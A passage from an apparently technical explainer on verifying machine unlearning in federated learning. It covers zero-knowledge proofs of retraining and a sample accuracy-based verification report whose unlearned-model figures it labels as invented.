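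*EFU* (2025) encrypts the updates so that the server can't skip the removal or distinguish it from ordinary training, but this doesn't show that the removal method works.

A proof of full retraining is much stronger. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The trainer commits to the data and the model, then proves that training without the removed data produced this model. Weights or predictions alone can't prove this, because a dishonest trainer can choose other batches that produce almost the same updates as the removed examples. *zkUnlearner* prevents this by using publicly verifiable randomness to select the batches. Near-duplicates of the removed data can still reproduce its influence, and the method only flags them. But if another client legitimately holds the same image, that image's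 influence should remain.

The main obstacle to proving removal is the amount of computation required. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and proves an approximate removal instead, which leaves open how much of the client's influence remains. A proof of the removal steps also doesn't show that the server and the other clients have deleted their old copies of the model. Someone still has to compare the deployed model with the one in the proof to confirm that they match.

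### A sample report

The figures below for the original and retrained models come from Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The unlearned model and its result are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model examined | Unlearned model after 20 further training rounds, identified by the hash of its file |
| Reference | Three models retrained without the client, with the same settings and different random seeds |
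| Data | All 5,000 training images of the leaving client, one of ten |
| Measure and direction | Accuracy. The target is the retrained models' value, and both higher and lower results count against the removal |
| Variation range | Retrained models: 79.06%, 80.28% and 80.49%. Expected range for another retrained model: 76.1% to 83.8% (95%, assuming a normal distribution) |
| Original model | 99.37%, outside the range, so the measure can detect this client |
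| Result | 82.6%, inside the range |
| Permitted conclusion | Overall accuracy on the forget data does not distinguish this model from a retrained one. Accuracy up to about 4 points too high would also have passed |
| Not tested | Individual images, altered copies, internal representations, and whether the server deployed this model |

A result of 86% would be evidence that the model is more accurate on the client's data than variation between retraining runs can explain. It would not show how much of the client's data the model remembers, or whether anyone could recover that data.

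For a held-back comparison, the held-back data is the reference, and the random splits give the variation range. The report should also give the gap before the removal. If the gap was clear before and is within the range afterwards, the client can conclude that this measure no longer separates its training examples from similar unseen ones, but not that the model matches a retrained one.
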